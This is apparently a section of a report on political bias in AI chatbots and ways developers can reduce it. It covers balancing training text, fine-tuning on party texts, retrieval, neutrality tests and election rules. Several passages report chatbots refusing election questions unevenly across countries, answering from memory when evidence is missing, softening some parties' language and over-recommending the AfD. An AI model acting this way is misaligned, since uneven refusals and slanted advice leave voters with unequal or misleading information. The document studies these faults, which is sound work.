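Developers can try to reduce political bias when they assemble the training text, train the model further, supply documents with a question, and decide which questions the chatbot should answer. Researchers can also make two easy fixes in their own work by stating a politician's party in the persona prompt and replacing names with invented ones.

### Balancing the training text

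The obvious way to even out a model's knowledge is to add text about lesser-known politicians, but developers first have to find out what their training text already contains. Ceron and colleagues recommend that developers analyse political content while assembling training data and document how they filter it. Most developers publish little about this. Dalerci and colleagues scored the public documentation of 39 models in spring 2026 and found it weak on training-data safeguards and measures against bias. Developers that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored only slightly higher overall, mainly because they gave better guidance on using their models.

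The developer also has to decide what to equalise. Suppose a parliament has 100 members from Harbour, 40 from Hill and 10 from Meadow. Harbour won 50% of the vote, Hill 32% and Meadow 18%, but the electoral system favours large parties. The developer has room for 30,000 documents, each naming one member and their party. As in the earlier example, the chance that the model recognises a member named in n documents is n / (n + 200).

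| Target | Harbour: documents per member (chance of recognition) | Hill | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal text per politician | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) |
| Equal text per party | 100 (33%) | 250 (56%) | 1,000 (83%) |
| Equal text per vote won | 150 (43%) | 240 (55%) | 540 (73%) |

Training a model on the same amount of text about each politician gives every member the same chance of being recognised. But Harbour then gets ten times as much text as Meadow, so the model will probably learn Harbour's policies and language better. Training on the same amount of text about each party removes that advantage, but makes Meadow's backbenchers far better known to the model than Harbour's.

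Equal text per vote makes up for Meadow's shortage of seats, but it favours parties that did well at the last election. The Dutch CDA more than tripled its seats in 2025, so a corpus balanced on the 2023 result would have contained little about the party. A party founded since the last election would get no text. Equal text per party seems the most defensible choice for a chatbot that compares all the parties on a ballot, while equal text per politician suits a tool that answers questions about individual members.

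Nobody appears to have trained a model on text balanced in any of these ways and measured the effect on the gaps between parties. Adding one short biography per backbencher would probably not be enough, because models in earlier experiments barely learned new facts about rarely mentioned subjects.

### Further training on party texts

Training a model on what politicians say should improve its imitation of them. Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) tried this in *Llama meets EU* with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They trained five copies, each on the speeches of one political group in the European Parliament between 2009 and 2023. They gave each copy the 22 statements from EU and I, a voting aid for the 2019 European election, and compared its answers with the parties' own.

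The copies for the Greens, The Left and ID came closer to their groups' positions than those for the EPP and S&D. Chalkidis and Brandl suggest that the EPP and S&D are harder to imitate because they are broad alliances whose members hold varied views. The amount of text can't explain the difference, because the collection contains 25,455 speeches by EPP members and only 6,970 by ID members.

Another of their results supports this explanation. When the two researchers judged German parties' positions themselves, they agreed with the official answers 90% of the time for the Greens but only 75% for the CDU. More text of the same kind may therefore help little with a party whose statements even people find hard to interpret. The results for the trained copies are rough, though, because the option a copy chose often contradicted its explanation, and the researchers had to judge the explanations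 by hand.

Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, used about 100,000 comments that Swiss parliamentary candidates had written for Smartvote. They trained a small Llama 3 model on pairs of comments about the same issue in the same language, one from the party it was supposed to represent and one from another party. Let r be the odds the model gives the right party's comment divided by the odds it gives the other one. One part of the training penalty is

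−ln(r / (1 + r))

The penalty is 0.69 when the model finds both comments equally likely, and 0.22 when the odds of the correct party's comment are four times those of the other comment. It discourages the model from giving every party the same answer, a common fault in ChatGPT. When the researchers asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities, ChatGPT gave almost the same "yes" for the Social Democrats and the national conservative SVP.

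After training, the average overlap in wording between different parties' answers was 0.24, where 1 would mean the answers used the same words. This was about half of ChatGPT's score. Human judges preferred the trained model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, more often for their accuracy than for their nuance. These figures combine all the parties, so they don't show whether the gaps between parties narrowed.

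*ParliaBench* (2025) extends the method to five families of open models, training them to write parliamentary speeches. Each training example includes the speaker's party and a label such as "Right". Such labels could help a model distinguish parties, but could also teach it to rely on a party's reputation, which seems to have caused some of the errors about ID in the simulated votes. Ceron and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that changing a model's political leaning in one language affects its leaning in others, so a developer who trains a model on German party texts should also check its answers in other languages.

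### Supplying documents with the question

Retrieval can fill gaps in a model's knowledge without changing the model. *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (Chalkidis, 2024) measured how much it helps models predict parties' positions. Two Mistral models predicted whether each of 27 parties would agree with the 30 statements in the 2024 version of EU and I.

| Text supplied with the question | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8×7B |
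|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 82% |
| The model's own summary of the party and its likely view | 77% | 84% |
| Results of a web search | About 84% | About 85% |
| A passage chosen by experts | 91% | 91% |

With the right passage, the smaller model performed as well as the larger one, which suggests that they differed mostly in knowledge. The right passage also reduced the gaps between parties. Mixtral was less accurate for the EPP, Renew and the ECR than for the Greens and ID, and the experts' passages raised its accuracy by 5 percentage points for EPP parties and 15 for ECR parties.

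Chalkidis had the software search only the manifestos of seven European parties instead of the whole web. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, or about three answers out of 210, partly because the retrieved paragraphs were not always relevant. This is very weak evidence for curated sources over open web search, although the gains were clearer for the EPP and the ECR, the parties for which accuracy was lowest.

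Chatbots built on manifestos have also made many mistakes in practice. Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, tested two such chatbots before the 2025 German election. They asked the chatbots for five parties' positions on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements, with two wordings of the question, and compared the answers with the parties' own.

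Wahl.Chat, which also searches the web, gave a different answer from the party's in 25% of cases, ranging from 21% for the AfD to 32% for the Greens. Most of these errors involved a neutral position, but 5.5% of all answers were the opposite of what the party had said. For example, Wahl.Chat wrongly reported that the CDU and the FDP opposed allowing new heating systems to run entirely on fossil fuels.

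The other tool, Wahlweise, differed from the parties in 54% of cases, partly because the researchers counted refusals and missing information as neutral answers. Its answers depended more on how the question was worded than on which party it was about. It tended to answer "neutral" when that was offered as an option, and "no" when the question was only whether a party agreed.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, removed the search step to see how well newer models use the documents they receive. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash edited versions of the explanations parties wrote for the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer. Three other models graded the answers for accuracy, neutral presentation and appropriate confidence. When the passage was clear, the gaps between the seven German parties almost disappeared, with scores ranging from 94% to 99%.

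The models also relied on the passage when it contradicted what might be expected of a party. When the researchers replaced a party's passage with one from its most distant opponent, the average score stayed within a percentage point of the original. This should help parties whose positions differ from their reputation, but a chatbot will probably also repeat an incorrect document as closely as a correct one.

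Gaps between parties were larger when the evidence was poor. In the German test, average scores fell to 86% with no relevant passage, 85% with a vague one and 80% with contradictory ones. With no relevant passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to state the party's position. The other two models usually noted that the evidence was missing but often answered from memory. Qwen did this most for the left-wing party Die Linke, which scored 28 points below the other parties. Models tended to merge contradictory passages about two newer parties, the German BSW and the Dutch BBB, into one position instead of pointing out the conflict.

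Even when the models had clear evidence, they sometimes toned down a party's language. In the German test, this affected the AfD most, and replacing its name with a neutral label reduced the problem. The models therefore seem to treat the same words differently depending on the party. However, no human checked the grades, and the grading models disagreed more about tone than about other signs of partiality.

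Retrieval therefore works well for parties' stated positions when the search finds a clear passage. It does not necessarily correct a chatbot's recommendations, since search made little difference to most of the strongest models tested in Japan. It also does not guarantee accurate answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which four major chatbots made a factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections.

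### Refusing, or sending voters elsewhere

Refusing every request for voting advice would avoid favouring a party, but chatbots refuse unevenly in Europe as well as in Japan. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot refused 20% of prompts about the 2024 European election and none about the US presidential election. It refused half of the prompts for Ireland and a quarter of those for Germany. ChatGPT refused 10% of the European prompts that researchers entered by hand but none of those they sent through its programming interface.

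Refusing also has a cost for people who know little about the parties. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, estimated it using survey answers from 6,022 people who voted in the 2025 German election. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's views on taxes and welfare, immigration, and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to that person. Gemini then recommended a party. The researchers scored the match between a voter and a party as

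match = −Σ w × |x − z|

Here x is the voter's position on an issue and z is the party's position according to political scientists, both on a scale from 1 to 11. The weight w is the issue's importance to the voter, from 1 to 5. A perfect match scores 0, and a two-point disagreement on an issue with a weight of 5 lowers the score by 10.

The party Gemini chose matched just over half of the voters better than the party they had voted for, and about 12% worse. The predicted improvement was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the match was measured only on the three issues that Gemini's advice was based on, and people also vote for other reasons.

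The advice was also uneven. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of voters, while the matching formula did so for about 19%. For Die Linke, the figures were 2% and 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people the formula matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP, much as the Dutch chatbots directed right-leaning profiles to the PVV.

Official voting aids use open formulas of this kind, so a link to one would be more useful than a plain refusal. But Atkinson and Saproza point out that the people who use voting aids most are young, highly educated and very interested in politics. The people who would gain most from advice may therefore be the least likely to follow the link.

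The referrals that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for 2026 help people register, vote and follow the results, but they don't compare parties. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT shows American users voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works. It also shows vote counts from the Associated Press for the US and Brazil. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that directs American users to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service.

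Stammbach and colleagues suggest a compromise between refusing to answer and recommending a party. A model trained on party texts answers the question once for each party, and a second model combines the answers into an overview. The overview includes every party and avoids stating the model's own position, but it can only be as accurate as the model's knowledge of each party.

### What developers' neutrality tests measure

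Developers' own tests mainly examine models' default positions and how they treat users with different views. OpenAI took its test topics from US party platforms and cultural debates, and wrote five questions on each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, and strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI says early results suggest the same types of bias appear in other regions, but its detailed test covers American English.

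Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests to argue for Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing arguments and whether it refused.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
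| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Small differences among the top scores mean little, partly because some models ran with their developers' standing instructions and others without. The grader was a Claude model, but this is less of a concern because GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness grades 92% of the time. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's election policy, updated in October 2026, still refers to the company's 2025 test.

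Neither test measures what models know about parties or politicians in a multi-party system. Anthropic acknowledges that it focused on American politics and did not assess other countries. Commercial pressure may encourage this focus, since Fortune (2025) reports that AI companies have to deal with the Trump administration's new procurement rules and complaints about bias. The paired method would also need many more comparisons in countries with more parties, such as 28 pairs for the eight parties in Sweden's parliament instead of the single pair needed for two parties.

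Independent researchers Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, gave six models Swedish-language writing tasks before the 2026 election and compared the positions in the texts with those of all eight parties. The Social Democrats were closest to every model, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant within any model after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers conclude that no model clearly preferred a party. It would still be surprising for all six to be closest to the same party by chance alone, although models trained on similar text are not independent evidence.

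### Rules on election answers

EU law addresses the problem mainly through risk assessment. Peters and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act require assessments of AI applications that influence elections, but that there is no standard test for this. A company could therefore report a high score for treating two sides evenly without checking whether its chatbot knows the smaller parties on a ballot.

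Brazil went further on 2 March 2026, when its electoral court approved new AI rules (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). According to Courthouse News, chatbots may not recommend votes, favour candidates or prioritise information about particular contenders. The ban applies even when a user asks for a suggestion (The Rio Times, *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps*).

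The rule on prioritising information could matter more for uneven knowledge than the ban on recommendations. A chatbot that gives detailed answers about one candidate and almost nothing about another might break that rule without recommending anyone. But even the simpler ban proved hard to enforce. In April, six months before the presidential election, chatbots were still answering questions about who the best candidate was, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026).
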